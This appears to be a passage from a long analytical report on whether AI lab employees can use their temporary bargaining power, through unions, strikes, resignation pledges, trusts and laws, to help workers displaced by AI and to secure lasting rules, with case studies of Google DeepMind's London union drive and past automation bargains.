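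Even a large gift to displaced workers would be charity, because the donor would decide who gets the money, how much and when. A donor-advised fund holds donations until the donor recommends a charity. Shares in one could stay there indefinitely, even after the lock-up ends, because the law sets no annual minimum for payouts. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity, but in its listing document the company calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

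Gifts of shares do have one advantage for displaced workers. If AI replaces much human work, the companies that sell it will probably become more valuable, and so will any shares set aside for charity. More money would then be available just as more people needed it. But displaced workers would have no right to any of it. If donors lost interest or decided another cause was more urgent, the recipients could neither strike nor sue. Leicht expects such generosity to fade gradually, with recipients told to be grateful for what they get.

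### How employees have treated contractors and data raters

The closest test of whether AI employees would side with displaced workers is how permanent staff have treated lower-paid people who work on the same products. Contract staff, who have made up most of Alphabet's global workforce since 2018, include data raters who check and rewrite the answers of Google's AI systems. If permanent staff won't make sacrifices for people who improve their own models, they seem unlikely to make them for displaced claims handlers they have never met.

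Google's permanent employees have sometimes supported contractors. In 2019, more than 900 Google workers signed a letter protesting the company's decision to cut short the contracts of 34 people who worked on Google Assistant. Google announced minimum standards for contractors' pay and benefits at about the same time. The signatories publicly opposed their employer, but risked much less than if they had refused to work.

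The Alphabet Workers Union, founded in 2021, admits both permanent employees and contractors and belongs to the much larger Communications Workers of America. It therefore already has the kind of structure that an alliance with displaced workers would need. Permanent staff at DeepMind's American offices can also join.

The union has had some success. In February 2023, its members rallied outside a Google office in New York over contractors' low pay and benefits. Later that month, thousands of contractors got a raise (Alba, 2023, *Thousands of Google contractors just got a raise after union protested*). But contractors who organised could also lose their jobs. That summer, the consulting firm Accenture cut a team that worked for Google from about 130 people to 40 while the team was trying to unionise. It told them to train their replacements in India and the Philippines, according to Fortune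 (2023). Accenture said it was responding to its client's needs.

The case closest to the labs involved GlobalLogic, a contractor that employed about 1,400 raters for Google in 2025. The most experienced raters had started at $28 to $32 an hour, but GlobalLogic later brought in people through other agencies for $18 to $22, according to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*. A full-time rater at $30 an hour earns about $60,000 a year, while OpenAI's average stock-based pay in 2025 was 25 times that, not counting salary. The Nation (2025) reported that one rater, Levario, spent a year as a temporary worker without paid time off or holiday pay.

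Raters began to organise in late 2023, and about 60 had joined the union by early 2024. In February 2025, Levario circulated a union survey about pay and working conditions. That same month, GlobalLogic introduced a new policy on its internal "social spaces", and the union filed a complaint alleging that the company was illegally silencing workers. Levario told Fortune (2025) that raters who pressed for better conditions faced intimidation or dismissal.

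That August, more than 200 contractors on Google's AI products lost their jobs without warning, according to HR Grapevine's *'Cut off'* (2025). Workers alleged that the cuts were part of an effort to silence protests over pay and conditions. No Gemini researchers are known to have threatened to stop work on the contractors' behalf, then or in 2026. Some researchers may have complained privately or paid union dues, but neither would have put much pressure on Google.

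This may be partly because the raters worked for a different company, GlobalLogic. Google could say that GlobalLogic was responsible for their pay and dismissals, and many researchers may never have met a rater. The Nation suggests that having so many companies involved can discourage solidarity. But displaced workers will usually be even more remote from a lab's employees. Most will have worked for a lab's customer, or for a competitor of that customer, and won't have contributed to the lab's products.

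The raters had a clear demand and a union that could unite them with permanent staff, but as far as anyone outside Google can tell, researchers weren't willing to make a serious sacrifice for them. This is a discouraging precedent, though not a conclusive one, because the union was small and few researchers may have known about the dispute.

### The absence of a campaign for displaced workers

No major campaign by lab employees has focused mainly on the interests of displaced workers. Earlier campaigns concerned military contracts, OpenAI's leadership and the pace of AI research. A 2024 letter from current and former OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees asked for whistle-blower protection (South China Morning Post, *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*). The union campaign at DeepMind's London office is mainly about military work.

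"Pacing the Frontier" could help displaced workers indirectly, because slower progress would give them and their governments more time to adjust. A few signatories had this in mind, including Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, who wrote that slowing down would give society time to deal with "economic and cultural shocks". But of the 70 signatories who left public comments, only one, Francesca Surraco of Anthropic, mentioned labour markets, and none asked for anything specific for people who lose their jobs. The comments concentrated on the letter's subject, the automation of AI research, so signatories who didn't mention jobs weren't necessarily indifferent to them.

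More than 200 economists, AI researchers and executives signed "We Must Act Now", a statement published the same month that called on governments and businesses to prepare for an economic transformation that could exceed the Industrial Revolution, according to CMS (2026). The signatories included Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and executives from Google and OpenAI. The statement asked for preparation in general and was not a staff campaign. Nobody threatened to withhold work if governments or labs did nothing.

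Lab employees may not have campaigned on jobs because they see other dangers as more urgent. A DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that American lab workers care more about AI's risk to humanity's survival than about military contracts, and people who fear that AI might kill everyone could reasonably treat unemployment as a lesser problem too. They may also think that helping the unemployed is the government's responsibility. Displacement is also harder to oppose than a military contract because it results from thousands of customers' decisions rather than one specific decision, so no single refusal would prevent it.

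### The problem of timing

The number of displaced workers will probably grow as lab employees lose the power to help them. The earlier bargaining examples roughly illustrate this.

| Stage | Cost to the company if its employees refuse to work | Displaced workers |
|---|---|---|
| Agents do little of the research | 25 | Few |
| Agents do most of it but need people to direct them | 75 | Growing, mainly in some occupations |
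| Agents can carry on alone | 15 | Possibly very many |

The best time for an alliance is the middle stage, when layoffs have begun but labs still depend on their researchers. The industry seems to be in that stage now, but the stage may be short because labs expect to finish handing AI research over to agents between 2027 and 2028. Other industries could take years longer to adopt the same technology, so many of the people it displaces might lose their jobs only after lab employees have lost most of their bargaining power.

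AI may replace call-centre agents and bookkeepers well before it can choose good experiments. Researchers would then still be hard to replace, and so have bargaining power, when many other workers had lost their jobs. Laws passed in response to mass layoffs could also prolong employees' power by slowing the labs down.

Displaced workers' own political power could grow later, because they keep their votes. Sun thinks AI could become a leading issue in the 2028 US elections. If people have no way to negotiate, Sun expects them to turn to less effective protest, such as campaigns against data centres, and in a few cases to violence. By the time displaced workers have enough votes to make governments listen, lab employees may be able to offer only money and inside knowledge, which would be useful but wouldn't stop a lab from releasing a product.

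An alliance would therefore have to start before most of the people it was meant to help had lost their jobs. Lab employees can't consult people who don't yet know that AI will displace them, but they could work with unions in the occupations most at risk. The Communications Workers of America represents many call-centre workers, so a DeepMind researcher in California could join the same parent union as people whose jobs Gemini may replace. That union could speak for call-centre workers while they still had jobs, but it would have a much weaker connection to graduates who never got a call-centre job.

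## Turning temporary bargaining power into lasting rules

Any deal that lab employees make for displaced workers or anyone else will matter most after the labs have stopped needing those employees. By then, a lab could break the deal without delaying its models. Economists call this a commitment problem. One side wants to make a promise now, but everyone can see that it will have no reason to keep it later.

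### Why promises may not be enough

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson use this problem to explain why nineteenth-century Western elites who feared revolution gave poorer people the vote instead of handing out more money and keeping power. They argue that unrest fades when times improve, and rulers who promised to keep sharing their wealth then have no reason to do so. People know this, so the promise doesn't satisfy them. The vote can satisfy them because it gives them a say over taxes even when there is no unrest.

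Suppose a revolution would be worth 60 to the poor, and the rich can afford to pay them 10 a year for the next 20 years. If the rich promised this and kept their word, the poor would receive 200 and have no reason to revolt. But the rich pay only in years when they fear a revolution. If that is every second year, the poor can expect 100, which is still more than 60. If it is only two years out of the 20, they can expect 20, and they will want a share of power instead. So the less often a group can make its threat, the more reason it has to insist on institutions.

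Britain's voting reforms of 1832 and 1867 both followed serious unrest, which fits this account. Other explanations fit too, since parties were competing for new voters and some of the elite wanted governments to spend more on public services.

Lab employees are in an extreme version of this position, because their threat may never return once agents can carry on research alone. Google already dropped its 2018 pledge on weapons once its staff were in a weaker position.

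The analogy fails in several places, mostly to the employees' disadvantage. A revolution could take everything from a ruling class, whereas a walkout would set back a lab's research by some months, so the lab will concede less to avoid it. The poor also remained numerous after they won the vote, so millions of people could have protested again if the elite had tried to take it back. A few thousand former researchers couldn't do much to defend a rule that their old employer wanted to drop, so somebody else would have to defend it. Finally, the poor were demanding the vote for themselves, while the hope is that lab employees would demand something for other people.

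Lab employees can, however, hold a lab to a bargain more easily than people could hold nineteenth-century rulers, who answered to no higher authority. A lab is subject to courts and legislatures, so a contract, a trust or a law can bind it, at least while governments remain stronger than labs.

### Two earlier bargains over automation

Two groups of American workers have made this kind of trade while their bargaining position was strong but under threat. In October 1960, the US West Coast dockers' union, led by Harry Bridges, signed a mechanisation agreement with the shipping employers. The dockers' work rules had limited the weight of each load and required extra men and repeated handling of the same cargo. The agreement let the employers change these rules and bring in machines. In return, the employers agreed to pay about $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund for the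 dockers.

The agreement promised fully registered dockers that they would not be laid off because of the machines. The fund would make up their weekly pay if mechanisation left them short of work, and it paid older men to retire early. The agreement did much less for casual labourers and for the partly registered "B men", who did the same work as the registered men but had no vote in the union. Both groups absorbed the ups and downs in demand that the registered men no longer had to bear.

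Many dockers later felt that they had sold their rules too cheaply. In 1971 they began a 134-day strike, partly over how employers were staffing the new container terminals. They were still able to strike because the machines had not eliminated the need for dockers. Almost all the cargo still had to pass through a few ports, and each remaining docker handled much more of it. Lab researchers may be in a similar position now, while agents do most of the execution and people still direct them, but it may not last for decades as the dockers' position did.

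New York's newspaper printers made a starker bargain in 1974. Their union, led by Bertram Powers, had long been able to stop publishers from replacing hot-metal typesetting with computers. Under an eleven-year contract, the New York Times and the Daily News gained the right to automate as they pleased, and about 1,800 printers were guaranteed jobs for life. The deal gave nothing to young people who might have become printers, and it left the union with no new members to replace those who retired. In 1987, the union's national organisation merged into the Communications Workers of America, which now includes the Alphabet Workers Union.

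Even the lifetime guarantee depended on the employer's survival. The Daily News went bankrupt, and in 1992 a federal appeals court allowed it to reject the printers' contract so that a new owner could buy the paper.

Both groups gave up control over the technology in exchange for security for their existing members. A similar bargain would probably give lab employees more shares, and many of them already have plenty. Nobody represented the B men or the would-be printers in the negotiations, and displaced workers would also have no representation if lab employees negotiated without them.

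The dockers partly solved the commitment problem by collecting the money while they could still stop the ports. Lab employees could do the same by asking a company to put shares into an irrevocable trust for displaced workers now, instead of promising to help them later. The trust would need its own trustees and a legal duty to named groups of workers, so that someone would have the right and a reason to sue if the company tried to take the shares back.

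### The union drive at Google DeepMind

Lab employees have come closest to building a lasting institution of their own at DeepMind's London office, where two British unions, Unite and the Communication Workers Union (CWU), are acting for staff.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Staff begin organising after Alphabet drops its pledge on weapons |
| Early May 2026 | CWU members at DeepMind vote by 98% to seek recognition |
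| 19 May 2026 | Google declines, but offers talks through Acas, a state-backed conciliation service |
| 12 November 2026 | The unions apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, a tribunal that can require an employer to recognise a union |
| 1 December 2026 | Steinhorn reports that an election is still to come |

The unions had previously worked together on a campaign across Google's British business. Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* links that campaign to the 2023 layoffs, repeated reorganisations, and complaints about pay and disciplinary procedures. The Central Arbitration Committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025) lists a joint application concerning Google UK. The DeepMind drive is unusual because its main grievance is about how the company affects people outside it.

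Only employees who already belonged to the CWU took part in the 98% vote, according to CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). Fortune (2026) noted that DeepMind's staff as a whole had not held a vote. Obsolete's statement that UK employees had voted to unionise probably refers to the CWU members' vote. The CWU's statement doesn't give the number of members who voted, so the 98% figure can't show how the whole office would vote.

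After Google refused to recognise the union in May, the two sides had 20 working days for talks, which they could extend, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026). The talks evidently went badly. In WIRED's account, relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), the CWU's John Chadfield complained that managers left the matter to human resources staff, who treated it as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the company had listened to the union's supporters and opponents and had acted in good faith.

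Reports also differ on how many people the union would represent. WIRED reported roughly 1,000 staff in product-focused roles, and the CWU cited "over 1,000 workers" in May. Steinhorn gives 1,200 for the whole office. The office may have grown, or some of its staff may fall outside the proposed bargaining unit, the group the union would negotiate for. If the unions and Google can't agree on the unit, the committee will decide.

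The committee's guidance, *Statutory Recognition*, helps to explain the conflicting accounts of the ballot. A panel must first decide, within ten working days, whether to accept the application. Its decision was therefore due by about 26 November, unless it gave itself more time. On 12 November, the organisers told colleagues to expect a ballot in the coming months. Steinhorn's article, published on 1 December, describes the election as upcoming but doesn't mention a decision by the panel or a date for the vote. Most likely, staff expect to vote but the committee has not yet ordered a ballot.

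To get the application accepted, the unions must show that at least 10% of the unit are members, which means 100 to 120 people. If more than half are members, the committee can recognise the unions without a ballot. Otherwise they need a majority of those who vote. Had they applied before 30 October 2026, they would also have needed the support of 40% of the whole unit, or 400 people out of 1,000, but they applied 13 days after the rules changed. If only 300 people voted, 151 votes would now be enough, though managers would have little reason to fear a union with so few active supporters. The organisers hope that more than half the office will vote.

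If the unions lost a ballot, they could not apply again for substantially the same unit for three years. A loss in early 2027 would make them wait until early 2030, well after labs expect to finish the handoff.

A rival union could also block the application from Unite and the CWU. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google will let the union Prospect recruit at its British offices under a new law on access to workplaces. If two unions apply for overlapping bargaining units and both have enough members, the committee must reject both applications. An agreement between Google and Prospect that covered even some of the same workers could also block the Unite and CWU application. Neither Google nor Prospect has shown any sign of planning one.

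### Whether the union could bargain over ethics

DeepMind's staff want the right to refuse work on moral grounds and an independent body to oversee the company's ethics. According to WIRED, they also intend to demand that Google withdraw from its contracts with the American and Israeli militaries.

DeepMind's lawyers are mostly right about the limits on what the law can force Google to discuss. The *Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992* defines bargaining under compulsory recognition as negotiation over pay, hours and holidays. But it also lets the two sides agree to bargain over other matters, before or after the committee has recognised the union. Google can therefore negotiate over ethical refusal but doesn't have to.

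A voluntary agreement could cover more from the start. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) says voluntary recognition can extend to general terms of employment, recruitment, dismissal and the allocation of work. A right to refuse certain projects would fit fairly well under the allocation of work. However, the request Google turned down in May was for bargaining over "pay, hours and holiday", according to the company's statement in Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*. Unite's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* asks for the same three things. The unions seem to be seeking recognition through the compulsory route and hoping to bargain over more issues afterwards.

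That could work if they have something to trade, such as part of a pay rise. They could also threaten to strike. In May, JBizNews' *Google DeepMind UK Staff Move to Unionize* reported that organisers were discussing "research strikes", in which staff would pause work on products such as Gemini. A strike over employees' own duties would probably be easier to defend in a British court than one that aimed to cancel a military contract. Sofia Liguori, who was part of the union effort until she resigned, told Steinhorn that the labs could not afford a strike, though she was "not saying we are close to a strike".

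If Google staff won both of their main demands, the right to refuse work on ethical grounds and an independent ethics body, AI agents would weaken the first more than the second. An engineer could still decline to work on a targeting system with a clear conscience, but the military would get the system anyway if an agent did the job instead. The ethics body could keep its power, provided that it could block projects, that Google didn't choose its members, and that it could see what the agents were doing.

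The organisers hope that employees at the British offices of OpenAI and Anthropic will copy them. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that some Anthropic staff were becoming more open to organising, partly because they worried about how the company's governance concentrated power. This account is second-hand, and the same employee described Anthropic's staff as unusually devoted to their chief executive.

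### Other ways to make a rule last

**Whistleblower laws** protect employees whether or not they have bargaining power. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier AI developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a serious danger to the public or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. The law gives employees part of what current and former OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff requested in a 2024 open letter, and companies can't withdraw these protections.

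The law is narrow, however. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and it focuses on catastrophes. It would do little to help an engineer who objected to a lawful surveillance contract. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover more people, including contractors and former employees, and would stop companies from making them sign away their rights.

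Neither measure helps once AI agents have replaced most of the potential witnesses. A whistleblower law would then stay useful only if companies also had to keep records of the agents' work and let outside inspectors read them.

**Conditional pledges to resign** would help employees win a lasting rule, though a pledge isn't one itself. For example, each employee could promise to leave if the company drops a particular safety test and at least 300 colleagues have made the same promise. A lawyer would hold the names and reveal them only if the total reaches 300. Nobody would risk resigning alone, and before deciding whether to drop the test, managers would learn how many people would leave. Google didn't have that information when it signed its Pentagon contract.

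But no court would enforce a pledge to resign, so a company could still buy off the most important signatories with retention bonuses. The pledge would also give employees less bargaining power each year as AI agents improved. Employees would do better to use it once, to obtain something that doesn't depend on their labour, than to keep it in reserve.

**Staff seats on boards** would give employees formal authority. German law reserves half the supervisory board seats at companies with more than 2,000 employees for workers' representatives, although the shareholders' side can normally break a tie. A German company with Anthropic's 5,300 employees would have to comply. But companies with fewer than 500 employees generally need no worker representatives on their boards, so a lab that automated most of its jobs could eventually become exempt from such a law.

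The limited vote attached to Anthropic's Class E shares has a similar weakness, because it is useful only to people the company still employs. A board seat that passed to an outside body when the staff fell below a certain size would last longer. Board members chosen by employees might also vote for whatever raised the share price, because most of those employees would own shares.

**Required human sign-off** on AI releases would keep at least a few people necessary by law, but only if the company couldn't dismiss an officer for refusing to sign. European data protection law suggests a partial remedy. It requires many organisations to have a data protection officer and forbids them to dismiss or penalise that officer for doing the job. Data protection officers only advise and monitor, so a law on AI releases would also have to give its officers the power to refuse a release.

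The officer would also need time and independent help. Someone who relied on a summary written by the agents that built the model would probably approve almost every release. And the power would belong to one person, who might have quite different views from the employees who campaigned for it.

### How long employees have to secure such rules

The venture capitalist Michael Dempsey argued in March 2026 that about 12 months remained to build AI safety into lasting arrangements. In his view, customers had not rewarded caution, governments were unprepared, and competition was eroding voluntary commitments. Anthropic, for example, had removed a promise to pause development from its safety policy. He saw the people who build the models as the last real constraint, and only while the labs struggled to replace them. He guessed that safety researchers would remain scarce for another 12 to 18 months.

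Dempsey also expected stock market listings to change the labs' priorities. A handful of private investors might tolerate a delayed launch, but hundreds of thousands of public shareholders would reprice the company every second. He regarded "We Will Not Be Divided" as a high point for employee action because it had a simple moral issue, an obvious opponent and support across companies. It still failed, and he thought nobody would organise a petition about the right way to test a model for deception. He proposed making safety profitable by tying it to customers' certification requirements, service contracts and liability when an autonomous system fails.

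Commenters on the forum LessWrong raised several objections to Dempsey's argument. One thought labs might fund safety research mainly to keep their star capabilities researchers happy. If so, the scarcity of safety researchers would hardly matter, and the real deadline would be when AI could replace the stars, by which time it would be too late for anything else. Another doubted there would be any period when AI could do such complex research by itself and human safety work was still relevant. A third complained that Dempsey used "safety" for different things, including preachy refusals that annoyed customers but had little to do with preventing a catastrophe.

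The third objection weakens his claim that the market has rejected safety, because people who dislike a chatbot that lectures them may still want one that doesn't delete their files. The first objection moves the deadline but doesn't remove it, and it means capabilities researchers' support matters most.

Nine months later, part of his forecast looks right. Anthropic has listed its shares, and agents do far more of the research. But his account of how a listing changes a company doesn't fit Anthropic well, because its public shareholders can't outvote the co-founders. The pressure is more likely to come through employees' wealth, which now rises and falls with the share price. "We Will Not Be Divided" also wasn't the high point in signatures, since more people signed "Pacing the Frontier" five months later, though their employers opposed it less.

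Employees will probably lose different kinds of bargaining power at different times. They could lose the power to stop a release in 2028 and still have useful inside knowledge in 2030. But legislation is slow. SB 53 took effect about a year and a half after the 2024 letter on whistleblowing. If a new campaign took as long, employees who began in January 2027 would get a law in mid-2028, by which time the labs expect to have finished the handoff. Contracts and trusts could be ready much sooner.

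### Whether to leave or stay

People who object to what their lab is doing disagree about whether resigning helps. Hirschman worried that the people who care most about an organisation's decline are often the first to leave, which deprives those who stay of their most determined voices. For example, suppose a union wins a ballot by 210 votes to 190. If 25 of its supporters had resigned in protest before the vote, it would have lost by 190 to 185 and been unable to try again for three years.

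Liguori's resignation complicates that argument. The union drive lost her vote, as it would have if she had resigned quietly, but the publicity over her contract may have helped the people who stayed, who could not safely have published it themselves. Biddle emphasises that Liguori left over current military contracts rather than speculative fears about AI, which made her complaint harder to dismiss as science fiction.

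Those who stay often say they are saving their influence for a more important fight. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner considers this defence of the colleagues he criticises, and also asks how someone who signed the 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons can remain at the company. Waiting makes sense if their influence lasts. A senior researcher who gives way on a military contract in 2026 might prevent a reckless release in 2027. But if agents have taken over most of that researcher's work by 2028, the researcher's influence will have shrunk before it was used.

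Staying can also make people less willing to leave over an objection. They have more shares to lose each year, their friends work at the company, and an objection they have set aside several times becomes easier to set aside again. An employee who wants to stay for principled reasons could guard against this by writing down in advance what would make them leave and telling a few colleagues, which would make the plan close to a conditional pledge.

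Whether it is better to stay or leave also depends on the job. A safety researcher who leaves may be replaced by someone less worried about safety, while losing a capabilities researcher at least slows the work a little. The weeks before a ballot are a particularly bad time for an organiser to leave.

### Whether employees should have a veto

It is not clear that the public should want employees to have a permanent power to block what their lab does. Nobody elected them, and they are much richer than most of the people their decisions affect. They also worry about different things, having campaigned on weapons and the pace of AI but hardly at all on jobs. In 2023, OpenAI's staff used their power to defeat a board whose legal duty was to humanity. A government could fairly object that a few thousand engineers should not decide which lawful tools its armed forces may use.

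According to Steinhorn, DeepMind initially told staff that unions were not democratic. This is a weak description of unions, since the law requires the union to win majority support. The objection is stronger if it means that a majority of 1,000 people in London has no mandate from anyone else.

However, the people who would otherwise decide are not elected either. At Anthropic, any four of the seven co-founders control the general vote. When Google signed its Pentagon contract, neither the public nor Congress voted on the terms, and most of the people the military might watch or target were not American voters anyway. Taking power from employees would usually leave it with executives. Spreading it across several thousand people at least makes it harder for a few of them to do something terrible in secret.

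The case for letting individual employees refuse work is much stronger than the case for giving staff a collective veto. An engineer who refuses to build a weapon is deciding how to use their own labour, and hardly anyone thinks the state or an employer should be able to force them. A staff committee that could forbid colleagues to build it would be making policy for the company. However, the right to refuse will do less to restrain a lab as AI takes over the work.

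Employees could avoid much of this difficulty by using their power to strengthen institutions that answer to more people than the employees themselves do. They could demand that their lab accept inspections by a public regulator, support a law on human sign-off, or give displaced workers a legal claim on its profits. Elected politicians could amend such laws, and courts could enforce them after the employees had gone. Liguori thinks AI regulation can't succeed unless workers are free to speak, because they see the technology change before anyone else. Regulators would need to know what workers see even if employees had no vote on how to respond.
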